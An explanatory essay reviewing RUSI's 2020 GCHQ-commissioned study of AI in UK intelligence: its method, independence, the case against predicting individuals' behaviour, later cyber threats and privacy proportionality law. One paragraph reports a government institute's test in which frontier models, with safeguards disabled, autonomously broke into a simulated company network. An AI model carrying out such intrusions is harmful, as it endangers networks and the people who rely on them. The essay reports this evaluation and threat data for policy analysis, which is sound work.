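# RUSI's 2020 Study of Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security

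## Who commissioned the study, who wrote it and how it was made

*Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security: Policy Considerations* examines how Britain's intelligence agencies might use artificial intelligence (AI) and what safeguards they would need. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned and paid for the study. Alexander Babuta, Marion Oswald and Ardi Janjeva wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, which published it on 27 April 2020. They concluded that AI could help the agencies get through large volumes of data, mainly by picking out items for a human analyst to judge ("augmented intelligence"). They did not think AI could replace the analyst's judgement, and they expected little from systems meant to predict what a particular person will do. They proposed no new legislation, but wanted fuller policy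 and guidance on privacy and human rights within the existing law.

Babuta was a research fellow at RUSI who worked on policing, surveillance policy and data ethics. He later directed the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, and Government Transformation's *AI pivotal for national security decisions* quotes him in that role. Janjeva was a research analyst at RUSI who worked on subjects including organised crime and cyber-enabled fraud. Oswald, the lawyer of the three, was a fellow at Northumbria University and chaired the data ethics committee of West Midlands Police and its Police and Crime Commissioner. She and Babuta had published a RUSI paper on police algorithms two months before the study. None of the three biographies in the study mentions a background in computer science or in an intelligence agency.

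### Why GCHQ wanted it

On 21 January 2019 Paul Killworth, GCHQ's deputy director for strategic policy, spoke on the record to an invited audience at RUSI. Babuta wrote up the talk a month later in RUSI's *A New Generation of Intelligence*, and the study takes two of its GCHQ quotations from that commentary. In one, Killworth called for debates about AI that would "deliver the answers and approaches that will give us public consent". In the other, he said machine learning could improve GCHQ's operations and let it tackle large problems in ways it previously could not.

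The study's other GCHQ source is *GCHQ embraces AI, but not as a black box* (2019), by Jo Cavan, then the agency's director of strategy, policy and engagement, and Paul Killworth. The article answered a *Discussion Prompt* from about:intel, a website on intelligence policy, on whether AI would solve the agencies' "information overload". Babuta and colleagues quote its statement that "it is essential that AI is used ethically and is subject to effective oversight" as GCHQ's view. The quotation comes from the article's opening summary, which refers to GCHQ in the third person.

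The agencies' practical reason for being interested in AI was information overload. Their ability to collect data had grown faster than their ability to analyse it, and Babuta and colleagues call the resulting overload perhaps the greatest technical challenge facing the national security community. They also cite a 2015 report by David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, on problems besides volume, including encryption, scattered service providers and the difficulty of attributing a message to a person. Sir Andrew Parker, the outgoing head of MI5, told the Financial Times in January 2020 that AI interested him because MI5 needed to make sense of "the data lives of thousands of people" in close to real time. Cavan and Killworth wrote in about:intel that complaints of overload dated back to the telegraph traffic of the mid-nineteenth century, and that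 the real strain on an agency came from the pace of technological and social change.

GCHQ also expected its adversaries to use the same techniques. Cavan and Killworth mentioned hackers who could find software vulnerabilities automatically and states that could automate disinformation, none of them bound by British law or ethical standards. Babuta and colleagues repeat the point and treat it as strengthening what they call an "obligation to innovate".

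The talk of public consent followed earlier disclosures about surveillance. Killworth said at RUSI that GCHQ had learned from Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who leaked details of British and American surveillance, to discuss new techniques with civil society, academics and technologists. Without trust, he said, the agency would eventually lose the laws and powers it works under. Some of those powers had only recently become public. According to Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, the government first admitted to hacking computers for intelligence ("equipment interference") in February 2015. It disclosed the agencies' large collections of personal records that March and their bulk acquisition of phone and email records that November. Babuta and colleagues write that equipment interference and bulk powers were secret until 2015. This is slightly oversimplified,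 because one bulk power, bulk interception, already had a basis in an Act of 2000, though Anderson found the provision obscure.

Privacy International, a campaigning charity, challenged the collection of both the personal datasets and the communications records before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies. IBTimes UK reported that the tribunal held that both kinds of collection had breached the right to privacy for more than a decade. GCHQ therefore had good reason to want a public discussion of AI to begin before anyone could accuse it of hiding the technology.

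### The agencies, the law and bulk data

The study calls the UK's three intelligence agencies UKIC, short for UK Intelligence Community. MI5, the Security Service, investigates and disrupts threats such as terrorism and espionage, mostly inside the country. MI6, the Secret Intelligence Service, collects intelligence and carries out covert activity abroad. GCHQ gathers intelligence from communications around the world and protects the government's own communications.

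The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (IPA) governs most of their digital surveillance: intercepting communications, interfering with equipment, obtaining communications data (the who, when and where of a call or message, without its content) and holding bulk datasets. For the most intrusive powers it requires a "double lock", under which both a minister and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve a warrant. The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects how the agencies and other bodies use their powers and investigates errors. According to IPCO's *What we do*, it oversees more than 600 public authorities. Three earlier oversight bodies merged to form it in September 2017. The Home Secretary funds it, but IPCO's *Who we are* describes it as working independently of the government. It also has a panel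 of technology advisers, which was the only recommendation of Anderson's 2016 review.

Bulk data is data collected in large quantities, most of it about people of no intelligence interest. Anderson's examples of the agencies' bulk personal datasets include the passport register, the electoral register and the telephone directory, as well as records of travel and finance. He rejected the phrase "mass surveillance" for these datasets because, he argued, the law limits who may look at them and why. Campaigners replied that the intrusion begins when the state collects the data, regardless of who looks at it later.

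Bulk interception is the power that matters most for the study, because it collects far more than any staff of analysts could read. Babuta and colleagues base their account of it on Anderson, who divided it into collection, filtering and selection for examination. GCHQ first chooses which "bearers", or communications links, to tap. A single transatlantic cable may carry dozens of them. About 100,000 bearers made up the global internet at the time, and GCHQ had access to a tiny fraction, which it chose by the likely intelligence value of their traffic. Its systems then filter that traffic and automatically discard much of what seems least likely to be useful.

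GCHQ then applies queries to what remains. A simple query looks for a known telephone number or email address. A complex one combines several weaker clues, so that fewer innocent messages match by accident. The systems keep the matches and discard the rest. There are still too many matches to read, so analysts use their experience to decide which to open, and nobody ever reads the vast majority of the items collected. Babuta and colleagues saw room for AI in both the filtering and the analysts' final selection. They noted that Anderson described GCHQ's practice in 2016, and they gave no later account.

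RUSI's study uses "AI" chiefly to mean machine learning, in which programs apply statistical methods to find patterns or make predictions, and improve at a task as they take in more data. It cites the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, as a sign of rapid progress.

### How the authors worked

Babuta and colleagues drew most of their material from confidential interviews and focus groups. They consulted officials from the three agencies and other government departments, police and other law enforcement bodies, military organisations, private companies, academics, lawyers and civil society groups. They supplemented these with a "targeted" review of academic papers, research reports and government documents. A steering committee, whose members they do not name, commented on an earlier version of the paper.

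The study says almost nothing further about its method. It gives no number of interviewees, no breakdown by type of organisation, no dates and no list of questions, and it does not explain how participants were chosen or how disagreements among them were handled. A short "Note on Sources" warns that the study cannot always provide a specific source for a finding. It quotes no interviewee, even anonymously. All its quotations come from published documents or public statements, and its 133 footnotes cite open sources or explain terms. Although the study rests mainly on confidential research, a reader cannot tell whether a given claim reflects a consensus among the agencies or one person's remark in a focus group.

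GCHQ's role in designing the project is also unclear. In a footnote to their October 2019 article, Cavan and Killworth wrote that GCHQ was sponsoring the "second phase" of a RUSI project, in collaboration with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. The purpose was to develop principles and guidelines. The footnote links to Babuta's commentary on the January 2019 talk, so the talk may have been part of the first phase. The study mentions no phases, and its main text names the centre only as one of several bodies that advise on AI ethics.

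### How independent it was

GCHQ paid for the research, and the authors consulted people from across the agencies. They "omitted or sanitised" some content in consultation with "project partners", presumably including GCHQ. They do not identify these partners or say how much they removed or from which chapters. They state that the changes had no influence on the overall findings, but nobody outside the project can test that without the earlier text.

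When RUSI announced the commission, it promised to keep full editorial independence and said that funders in no way influence its findings. The research was still under way, so the announcement shows the institute's policy but not what happened when the partners reviewed the draft. Northumbria University's research catalogue lists the paper as a "commissioned report", which is a fair label.

Secrecy alone does not explain how little the authors disclose. Anderson, who worked on even more sensitive material in 2016, reported that his team had questioned about 85 intelligence officials and examined about 60 detailed case studies, and he published summaries of the cases. He too had to submit his text for security checking. He said this led to relatively minor changes and that no one had pressed him to alter his views. His team had security clearance and a public mandate from the government,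 which a think tank may lack, but the authors could have given the number of interviews and a sentence on the nature of the cuts with little risk to anyone.

The study's contents give mixed evidence about its sponsor's influence. The authors thank four outside readers by name, including Eric Kind (formerly Eric King), who had given witness statements for Privacy International in its litigation against GCHQ. His help does not amount to an endorsement, but a sponsor seeking a comfortable result would not have picked him. The authors' scepticism about prediction also fitted poorly with the plans of MI5 and counterterrorism police to make more use of behavioural analytics, meaning algorithms that draw conclusions about an individual from data.

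However, the study's general position is very close to the one GCHQ had already published. Cavan and Killworth had written that AI should augment human judgement, that it does badly where context matters or the past is a poor guide, and that its workings should be explainable. Some of the framing comes from even earlier, in Babuta's RUSI commentary of February 2019. The study repeats nearly word for word the commentary's passage on how the public expects the agencies both to protect against threats and to respect rights. The commentary also suggested that AI could reduce intrusion by leaving less data for people to read. These similarities suggest that GCHQ and the authors shared an outlook from the start, and that this probably shaped the study more than any cuts to the draft. They don't prove that GCHQ steered the findings.

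Readers can still check the case against predicting individual behaviour and the account of the law, since both rest on published research, though two footnotes misdate the IPA to 2019. Claims about the agencies themselves are harder to check. For instance, Babuta and colleagues complain that debate about AI tends to focus on extreme cases detached from how people currently use the technology. Yet they write throughout of potential uses and name no AI system that the agencies were then running, so readers lack the facts to judge the complaint.

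### How the press reported it

Two news reports implied that the researchers had more access to secret intelligence than they claimed. The BBC's *UK spies will need artificial intelligence* referred to "unprecedented access to British intelligence", and City AM's *British spies urged to use artificial intelligence to fight security threats* to "access to top-secret British intelligence". Babuta and colleagues claim only "closed-source research" and confidential interviews, and never mention classified documents. ITPro's headline, *UK spies need AI to counter cyber threats, says GCHQ report*, wrongly attributed the study to its sponsor, although the article correctly credited RUSI.

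Most of the coverage led with hostile uses of AI, which take up about four of the study's forty or so pages. The Financial Times ran the story on 30 April. RUSI's *UK intelligence urged to step up AI use to counter cyber threats* (2020) includes an extract in which Babuta warns that Britain might fail to keep pace with its adversaries. The BBC gave the fullest account, explaining why terrorism is too rare and too varied to predict reliably and reporting privacy advocates' fear that AI would lead the agencies to collect and analyse far more data about ordinary people. Babuta told the BBC that too much attention to dystopian possibilities risked stifling innovation. City AM's only outside comment came from a director of Darktrace, which sells AI security software and whose threat report the study cites. He called it a win for privacy when algorithms handle raw data instead of people, but Babuta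 and colleagues had found the experts divided on this.

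## What the study said AI could and could not do for intelligence agencies

Babuta and colleagues sorted the possible uses of AI into three groups: office work, cyber security and intelligence analysis. They saw benefits in each group and advised against only one use, predicting how a particular person will behave, which fell under intelligence analysis.

### Office work and cyber defence

The authors thought AI would bring the quickest gains in office work. Like any large organisation, an intelligence agency has to manage staff, keep accounts and move supplies. Their examples of software doing this work came from insurers, lenders and online shops. They suggested that government departments could use such software to book rooms, keep diaries, manage job applications and run routine background checks. Mistakes matter more in the last two tasks, because they can lose somebody a job.

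A more specialised use of AI is checking whether an agency has kept to the law. In 2019 Kilian Vieth and Thorsten Wetzling, of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, proposed that oversight bodies run software over the agencies' log files to find signs of improper database use. Babuta and colleagues thought AI could help with this and leave inspectors more time for difficult technical questions. Vieth and Wetzling meant the tools for outside inspectors making unannounced checks. Babuta and colleagues write more loosely of automating "compliance and oversight processes", which could also mean an agency auditing itself, and that would reassure the public much less than outside inspection.

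In cyber security, the main attraction of AI was speed. Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known threats, whereas a trained model can look for suspicious features in a program nobody has seen before. Similar software could learn a network's normal traffic and respond at once to anything unusual, including the activity of a disloyal employee. It could also use mouse movements or writing style to keep checking that the person at the keyboard is the one who logged in. The study quotes the vendor Darktrace for the claim that AI can spot new threats, and cites no independent test of how often such systems miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

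By late 2026 the British government was also using AI to find flaws in its own systems, a defensive task missing from the study's list. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, described the annual review of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ. A four-week pilot had grown into work on live government networks and found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. Automatic response to attacks was less advanced. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported a warning from David Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, that autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. The government has nevertheless allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

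### Language, video and bulk data

Babuta and colleagues focused mostly on intelligence analysis, beginning with software that processes audio, text and video. Automated transcription, translation and speaker identification would let analysts search recordings instead of playing them through. Other programs compare writing styles to suggest who wrote an anonymous text. AI can also pick out objects in video, match faces and cut long footage down to a few key frames. It can spare analysts from watching scenes of violence or sexual abuse.

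One of the study's video examples is a system the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University was developing for the US military. It was meant to alert operators to events such as someone planting a roadside bomb. The institute's long-term goal was "predicting future activities and events". Babuta and colleagues quote this goal without comment, a few pages before they reject the prediction of individual behaviour.

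This part of the study has held up best. Its example of progress in language AI was GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs and do basic translation, summaries and question-answering. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues interviewed officials in 2023 who already saw accurate summaries of large amounts of text as a good use for large language models.

The second analytical use the authors identified was filtering bulk data. They thought AI could make GCHQ's existing filters more accurate and find connections between separate datasets. They expected it to work best with an analyst and the software refining a search together. They did not estimate how large the improvement would be.

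Babuta and colleagues also drew a "crucial distinction" between flagging content for an analyst and using behavioural analytics to detect suspicious activity. This is hard to maintain in practice, because software that ranks messages by their likely interest relies on some assumption about what a person of interest would write. If it puts everything from one account near the top, it has in effect ranked the account's owner. They do not explain how an agency would tell when it had moved from flagging content to behavioural analytics. Hughes and colleagues later warned that a filter tuned too closely to familiar patterns may keep analysts looking in the same places while a new kind of threat develops elsewhere.

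### Why the authors rejected predicting individuals

An agency might want to predict behaviour in order to catch a disloyal employee, protect a politician, find someone open to recruitment as a source or stop a terrorist. After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, MI5 and counterterrorism police proposed making better use of data to detect worrying activity by current suspects, people whose cases they had closed and people they had never heard of. David Anderson reviewed their progress in June 2019 and concluded that behavioural analytics was "here to stay". He thought it could produce new leads as well as refine the assessment of old ones. Some indicators, such as an attempt to obtain a gun, point to an imminent attack. Others, such as personal frustration, are vaguer, but Anderson thought these might help in assessing people already under suspicion.

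Babuta and colleagues doubted that AI could make predictions about individuals. A statistical model learns from past cases, and there are far fewer terrorists to learn from than other violent offenders. Those few differ widely in background, behaviour and motive, so there is no consistent profile for a model to find. They also quote John Monahan, who concluded in 2011 that researchers had largely failed to find valid risk factors for terrorism. Without them, he wrote, assessing the risk an individual poses is impossible.

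The RUSI study's broadest evidence comes from research on families, not terrorism. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how American families were faring when a child was 15. The six outcomes included the child's school grades, eviction and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. They could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes had been kept back.

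The organisers scored each set of predictions against a very crude rival, which was to guess the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well and beat many of the teams. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, plus an earlier measure of the outcome. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were large for families that experienced the event and small for the rest. This is a bad sign for counterterrorism, where agencies are looking for the few people who will carry out an attack.

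The contest is still only an analogy. Salganik and colleagues warned that predictability would vary with the outcome, the data and the time span. The newest information their teams had was about six years old, whereas MI5 might know that a suspect tried to buy a gun last week.

Rarity also leads to false alarms, a problem that Babuta and colleagues do not work through. Suppose, in an example that is not from the study, that an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are planning attacks. Its test classifies 99% of planners and 99% of non-planners correctly. The test catches 99 of the planners, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, producing 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1 in 100 of the 10,098 alarms is real. If Monahan is right about risk factors, no actual test would come close to 99%.

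The same test works much better if other intelligence has already narrowed the field. With 100 planners among 10,000 people, it gives 99 true alarms and 99 false ones, so half the alarms are correct. This supports Anderson's caution in reserving the vaguer indicators for existing suspects. Even in the larger group, a flagged person is nearly 100 times more likely than average to be planning an attack. That could justify another look at a file but not an arrest, and reviewing 10,098 files would be a great deal of work for investigators.

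Babuta and colleagues also report that, since the 1950s, researchers in many fields have found statistical forecasts to be usually more accurate than the unstructured judgement of experts. But the authors reply that an accuracy rate for a group can mislead about any one member of it, and that methods that leave some room for professional judgement assess the risk of violence better than statistics alone.

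The authors' case against automated prediction is strong, but it does not show that analysts do better. If there are no valid risk factors for terrorism, analysts have none to use either, and Monahan's conclusion applies to risk assessment by people as much as by machines. But an analyst can weigh facts peculiar to one case, such as an informant's report, that were not in any model's data. The authors also state their conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. In the summary they call systems for predicting individuals "of limited value" for assessing threats, while in the chapter itself they call them "neither feasible nor desirable".

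### Augmented intelligence and its weak points

RUSI's 2020 study recommended augmented intelligence. Software would combine the information an agency already holds on a person from different sources and flag anything that seems significant. The analyst would then judge what the person intends and whether their state of mind has changed.

In support, Babuta and colleagues quote at length from an article by Paula Kift of Palantir's privacy and civil liberties team. Kift calls AI "overrated" and describes software that turns documents and tables into a chart of people, objects and events. Palantir sells such systems to intelligence agencies. The authors name the company but do not mention its commercial interest. They also quote Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police, who preferred the term "augmented intelligence" and thought the public would find the idea easier to accept. Neither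 quotation is evidence that the approach works, and the authors cite no trial comparing intelligence analysts with and without such a tool.

*Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* warns that an analyst may come to defer to the software, so that it in effect makes the decision. Deep learning models, which find patterns through many layers of calculation, are generally "black boxes", meaning that a user cannot see which factors led to a result. The study accepts this for some tasks but says it may be unacceptable when a system draws conclusions about an individual. It says systems should show their margins of error in terms a non-specialist can understand, and analysts should treat the output as one source among several.

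These measures do little about a third danger, that the software will leave out something relevant because it did not matter in past cases. Human review cannot correct this, since the analyst never sees the missing item. Babuta and colleagues say only that "care will be needed". A tool can also get worse after passing its tests. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases, as new data came to differ from their training data.

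Hughes and three co-authors, including Babuta, extended the question of trust to the ministers and senior officials who act on intelligence. They did the research at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) on commission from GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to intelligence assessments about a threat to an election. The assessments were based on invented output from a plausible AI system.

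The officials questioned the AI's findings much more closely than they would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would let an AI finding prompt an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action based on that finding alone.

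This is weak evidence against the over-reliance that Babuta and colleagues feared in 2020, even though it looks like the opposite. The officials knew that researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their behaviour. Babuta and colleagues were also worried about analysts who use a tool every day, not senior officials seeing its results for the first time. Hughes and colleagues expected the demand for reassurance to fade as people got used to AI.

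Hughes and colleagues proposed conveying uncertainty by summarising the technical detail in stages. An analyst would start with error rates and information about the training data, and reduce them to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency to date. The analyst would then combine these into a single confidence rating, which would inform the standard terms that British intelligence assessments use for probability. A minister could follow the result, and anyone who wanted the technical detail could ask for it. Hughes and colleagues also recommended formal accreditation for the AI systems and optional expert briefings before major decisions.

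They went beyond the 2020 study in one respect, arguing that if AI can find things other methods miss, refusing to use it breaches the professional standard that intelligence assessments should be comprehensive. They also listed behavioural analytics as one of the RUSI study's three "priorities", without repeating the study's verdict against predicting individuals' behaviour. A reader who knew the study only from this summary would think it more favourable to behavioural analytics than it was.

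### The threats it foresaw, as of late 2026

Babuta and colleagues divided the threats from hostile uses of AI into digital, political and physical. The digital threats they expected were malicious software that keeps changing to avoid detection, deceptive messages tailored to each victim, and tampering with the data that trains other people's AI. They thought the most capable hostile states probably had such tools already or were developing them, and that criminals would follow.

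Babuta and colleagues were right about the direction. By November 2026 the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributed largely to easily available hacking software and cheap AI models. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using one of the leading tools. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reports that the NCSC expects AI to increase the scale of attacks that rely on deceiving people, as Babuta and colleagues had expected.

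They were less accurate about stealth, having suggested that shape-changing malware could become virtually undetectable. According to Martin, the NCSC found the AI attack tools of 2026 "noisy" and easy to detect, though it warned that later ones might not be. It also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen.

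The biggest omission from the study's list of digital threats is AI that finds flaws in software, which Cavan and Killworth had mentioned in 2019. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that this would be the most significant AI development in cyber security. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November 2026 that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale once unimaginable.

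On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test therefore shows what the models can do against an undefended network, which is still far more than Babuta and colleagues described.

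RUSI's study identified deepfakes, which are realistic but false videos or recordings, as a political threat. Its British example was a video that campaigners made as a warning during the 2019 election campaign, in which Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn appeared to endorse each other. Experts could still identify such fakes easily, but perhaps not before people had voted. That worry remains reasonable, and it does not depend on how good the fakes become. It is hard to score as a forecast because the study gave no date or probability of its own. The study mentioned GPT-2 only as an opportunity for analysts, although a program that writes fluent text is just as useful for producing disinformation.

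The RUSI researchers considered physical threats less immediate. These included terrorists using drones or driverless cars, and attackers exploiting the growing number of connected devices and the links between power, transport and other essential services. The danger to essential services is now much more immediate. According to Martin, the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals or others will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and its supporting systems in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed about three-quarters had links to states, but the figure does not show how many involved AI.

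The study's least accurate prediction so far is about AI itself. Babuta and colleagues wrote that general AI, if achievable, was by wide agreement "many decades away", but they cited no source. They meant a machine with the agency, reasoning and adaptability of a human brain, and whether any model of late 2026 qualifies is debatable. They also classed all existing AI as narrow, meaning it performs one defined task, such as playing chess or translating documents. That description does not fit the GPT models of 2026, which handle language as GPT-2 did but can also plan and carry out a long attack on a network.

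The study's advice on analysis was written for tools that do one job and hand the result to a person. An AI agent that completes a long task by itself leaves fewer natural points for an analyst to step in, so an agency has to build them in. Such advances have less effect on the study's objection to predicting terrorists, because even a more capable model has few past attackers to learn from. In the example of a million people, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 innocent person in 10,000 for even half its alarms to be right.

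## Whether machine analysis of personal data invades privacy, and when it is proportionate

Even an accurate AI system may intrude too far on privacy for an agency to use it lawfully. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and people can enforce it in British courts under the Human Rights Act 1998. The state may interfere with the right for reasons such as national security, if it has a legal basis and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges decide whether an interference is necessary by asking whether it is proportionate. Proportionality came from German administrative law, as Lord Reed explained in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (2026), and British courts formally recognised it only in 2001.

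Babuta and colleagues used the version of the test that the Supreme Court set out in 2013. It consists of four questions:

1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the objective?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Given these answers and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

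The UK Supreme Court case *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) was about financial restrictions, not surveillance. The Treasury had restricted an Iranian bank's access to British financial markets over its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme, and a majority of the judges struck the restriction down as disproportionate. Lord Reed dissented, although the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) uses his judgment as its guide to the test. He and Lord Sumption disagreed over the last two of the test's four questions. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) mentions this disagreement and cites research in which legal experts' policy preferences appeared to affect whether they found a measure proportionate. The four questions make it easier to see where two people differ, but answering them still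 takes a lot of judgement.

### Permission to collect and permission to analyse

The main legal problem that Babuta and colleagues identified is that the existing approval process concentrates on the collection of data, while AI can change what an agency learns from that data years later. A store of call records reveals far more once software can map everyone's contacts than it did when analysts looked up one number at a time. IPCO's technology advisers had made a similar point in 2018, writing that the intrusion from holding data is "not a fixed impact" and depends partly on what other data an agency can combine with it. Eric Kind had told MPs in 2016 about an "intermediary stage" between collection and human review, which might need its own safeguards.

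*Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* proposed that agencies reassess necessity and proportionality whenever they apply a new method of analysis to data they already hold. It recommended doing this through internal processes and did not propose requiring a new warrant, so the people reassessing a tool might be colleagues of those who want to use it.

They observed that the agencies already had something similar. According to IPCO's report for 2018, GCHQ analysts had to write a statement justifying each query of bulk data, and the inspectors found these statements good enough. But that safeguard applies only when an analyst makes a query, and a program that transcribes or scores every item as it arrives does much of its processing before then. Janjeva and colleagues found some support for wider reassessment in the IPA, which allows intercepted material to be selected for examination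 only when this is necessary and proportionate "in all the circumstances". They take this to require a new judgement each time, whether a person or a program does the selecting.

### Whether a machine can intrude

The simplest argument for automated analysis is that no person examines the data. Richard Posner, an American judge, wrote in 2005 that the collection and processing of data by machines "cannot, as such, invade privacy". *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) places his view in an increasingly popular line of argument, and questions it.

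Babuta and colleagues report a milder version of this argument, that AI could reduce the amount of personal data people have to look at and pick out targets more precisely, which would mean less collateral intrusion on people who are of no interest. A government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that selection by machine does invade privacy, but he thought it mattered that this was not at first "apparent to human consciousness".

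The European Court of Human Rights has long held that collecting and keeping personal data can interfere with privacy, whether a person or a machine reviews it. David Anderson noted in 2015 that the court took the same view of filtering without human involvement, and that English judges had been slower to do so. Babuta and colleagues also quote the researcher Ronja Kniep, who argues that if automatic storage violates privacy, analysis more sophisticated than a keyword search must violate it even more. They add that AI may lead an agency to process material it would once have left alone for lack of staff, and that a faulty result may send investigators after the wrong person.

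The High Court considered this question in 2019, when Liberty, a civil liberties group, challenged the bulk powers in the IPA. In *Liberty v SSHD & SSFCA*, Singh and Holgate (2019) recorded that both sides accepted there was an interference with privacy at every stage, including when an agency obtains and keeps the data. The government argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion until data was selected for examination. Liberty called this "dangerous and artificial" and contrary to decades of Strasbourg rulings. It also argued that people who may be under surveillance at any time will be more careful about what they search for online or write in a diary. The judges rejected the challenge, but Liberty had held back some of its arguments because the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber was about to rule on whether bulk interception was acceptable in principle.

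### What the European courts decided

Babuta and colleagues quote *Big Brother Watch v UK*, a 2018 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights called bulk interception a valuable means of countering terrorism and serious crime. That judgment was provisional, because the court's Grand Chamber had reheard the case in July 2019. In May 2021 the Grand Chamber ruled that states may intercept communications in bulk, but that Britain's regime under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 had violated Article 8. Ministers had approved warrants without any independent check, and the warrant applications had not described the kinds of search terms GCHQ would use. By the time of the ruling, the double lock in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had already addressed the lack of an independent check.

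The Grand Chamber partly agreed with each side about whether machine analysis invades privacy. It held that Article 8 applies at every stage, starting with interception, and that the interference grows as the process continues. It also held that safeguards matter most when an agency analyses information about a particular person or an analyst examines the content of a message. Because the first of these conditions does not mention a human reader, software that builds a profile of someone could count as a serious intrusion before any analyst opens the file, although the court was not considering modern AI.

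The study also noted that Privacy International's case over the agencies' bulk collection of communications data was pending at the EU's Court of Justice. In October 2020 the court ruled that EU law applied even though the purpose was national security, and that a government could not make phone and internet companies hand over everyone's traffic and location data. Britain had already left the EU, and EU law applied there only until the end of that year. Babuta and colleagues had expected EU rights law to matter after that too, because the EU would consider it when deciding whether Britain protects data well enough to receive it freely from Europe.

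Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, argue that the Strasbourg court has in effect stopped applying a structured proportionality test to mass surveillance. They say it instead checks that a state has suitable procedures and accepts national security almost as an exemption from Article 8. They write that the Luxembourg court has recently begun to do the same, and that Strasbourg trusts Western European governments far more than Russia's or Hungary's. Reed, who thinks the Strasbourg judges are right to allow states some latitude, similarly noticed that in free expression cases the judges stated much the same principles for Russia and France but applied them differently, without clearly explaining why.

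Duroy and Scheinin see one hopeful sign in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), in which, they argue, the court recognised a core of the right to privacy that no security interest can override. They concede that this may remain an isolated judgment against an unpopular state.

They argue partly that mass surveillance does not work well. They cite SURVEILLE, a research project that in 2015 rated the usefulness of such surveillance as medium at best and its intrusion on rights as extremely high. They also think terrorists are too rare for a general search of communications to find them. In the government's evidence in the 2019 case, by contrast, Home Office official James Dix stated that bulk data analysis had played a significant part in every major counterterrorism investigation of the previous decade. Both claims could be true, since an agency can use bulk data to trace a known suspect's contacts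 as well as to look for unknown plotters. Anyone judging proportionality has to specify which the agency is doing.

### An example with a million calls

Suppose an agency has stored recordings of 1,000,000 calls. Analysts used to choose 2,000 to listen to, and nobody heard the rest. The agency then installs software that transcribes and searches all the calls, and analysts open 500.

Under the government's 2019 argument, meaningful intrusion has fallen by three-quarters, from 2,000 calls to 500. Under Liberty's, it has risen, because the agency was already interfering with the callers' privacy by keeping the recordings, and now it also searches the words of 998,000 calls that nobody would have listened to. If the agency keeps the transcripts, it can search them again next year for something else with almost no effort.

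The Supreme Court's first question, whether the objective is important enough, depends on why the agency is searching. Preventing a bombing plainly is, whether or not the agency uses software. On the second question, whether the method is connected to the objective, the agency would need evidence that the software finds relevant calls. If it transcribes standard English well but the suspects' dialect badly, that connection is weak.

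The disagreement about machines matters most for the third question. If the old method would have found the same plot, the software is the less intrusive choice by the government's measure, but the old method is by Liberty's. The agency might also be able to search only the 20,000 calls involving numbers already under suspicion and delete the transcripts after a week. If this would work nearly as well, the case for searching all one million calls is very weak by either measure.

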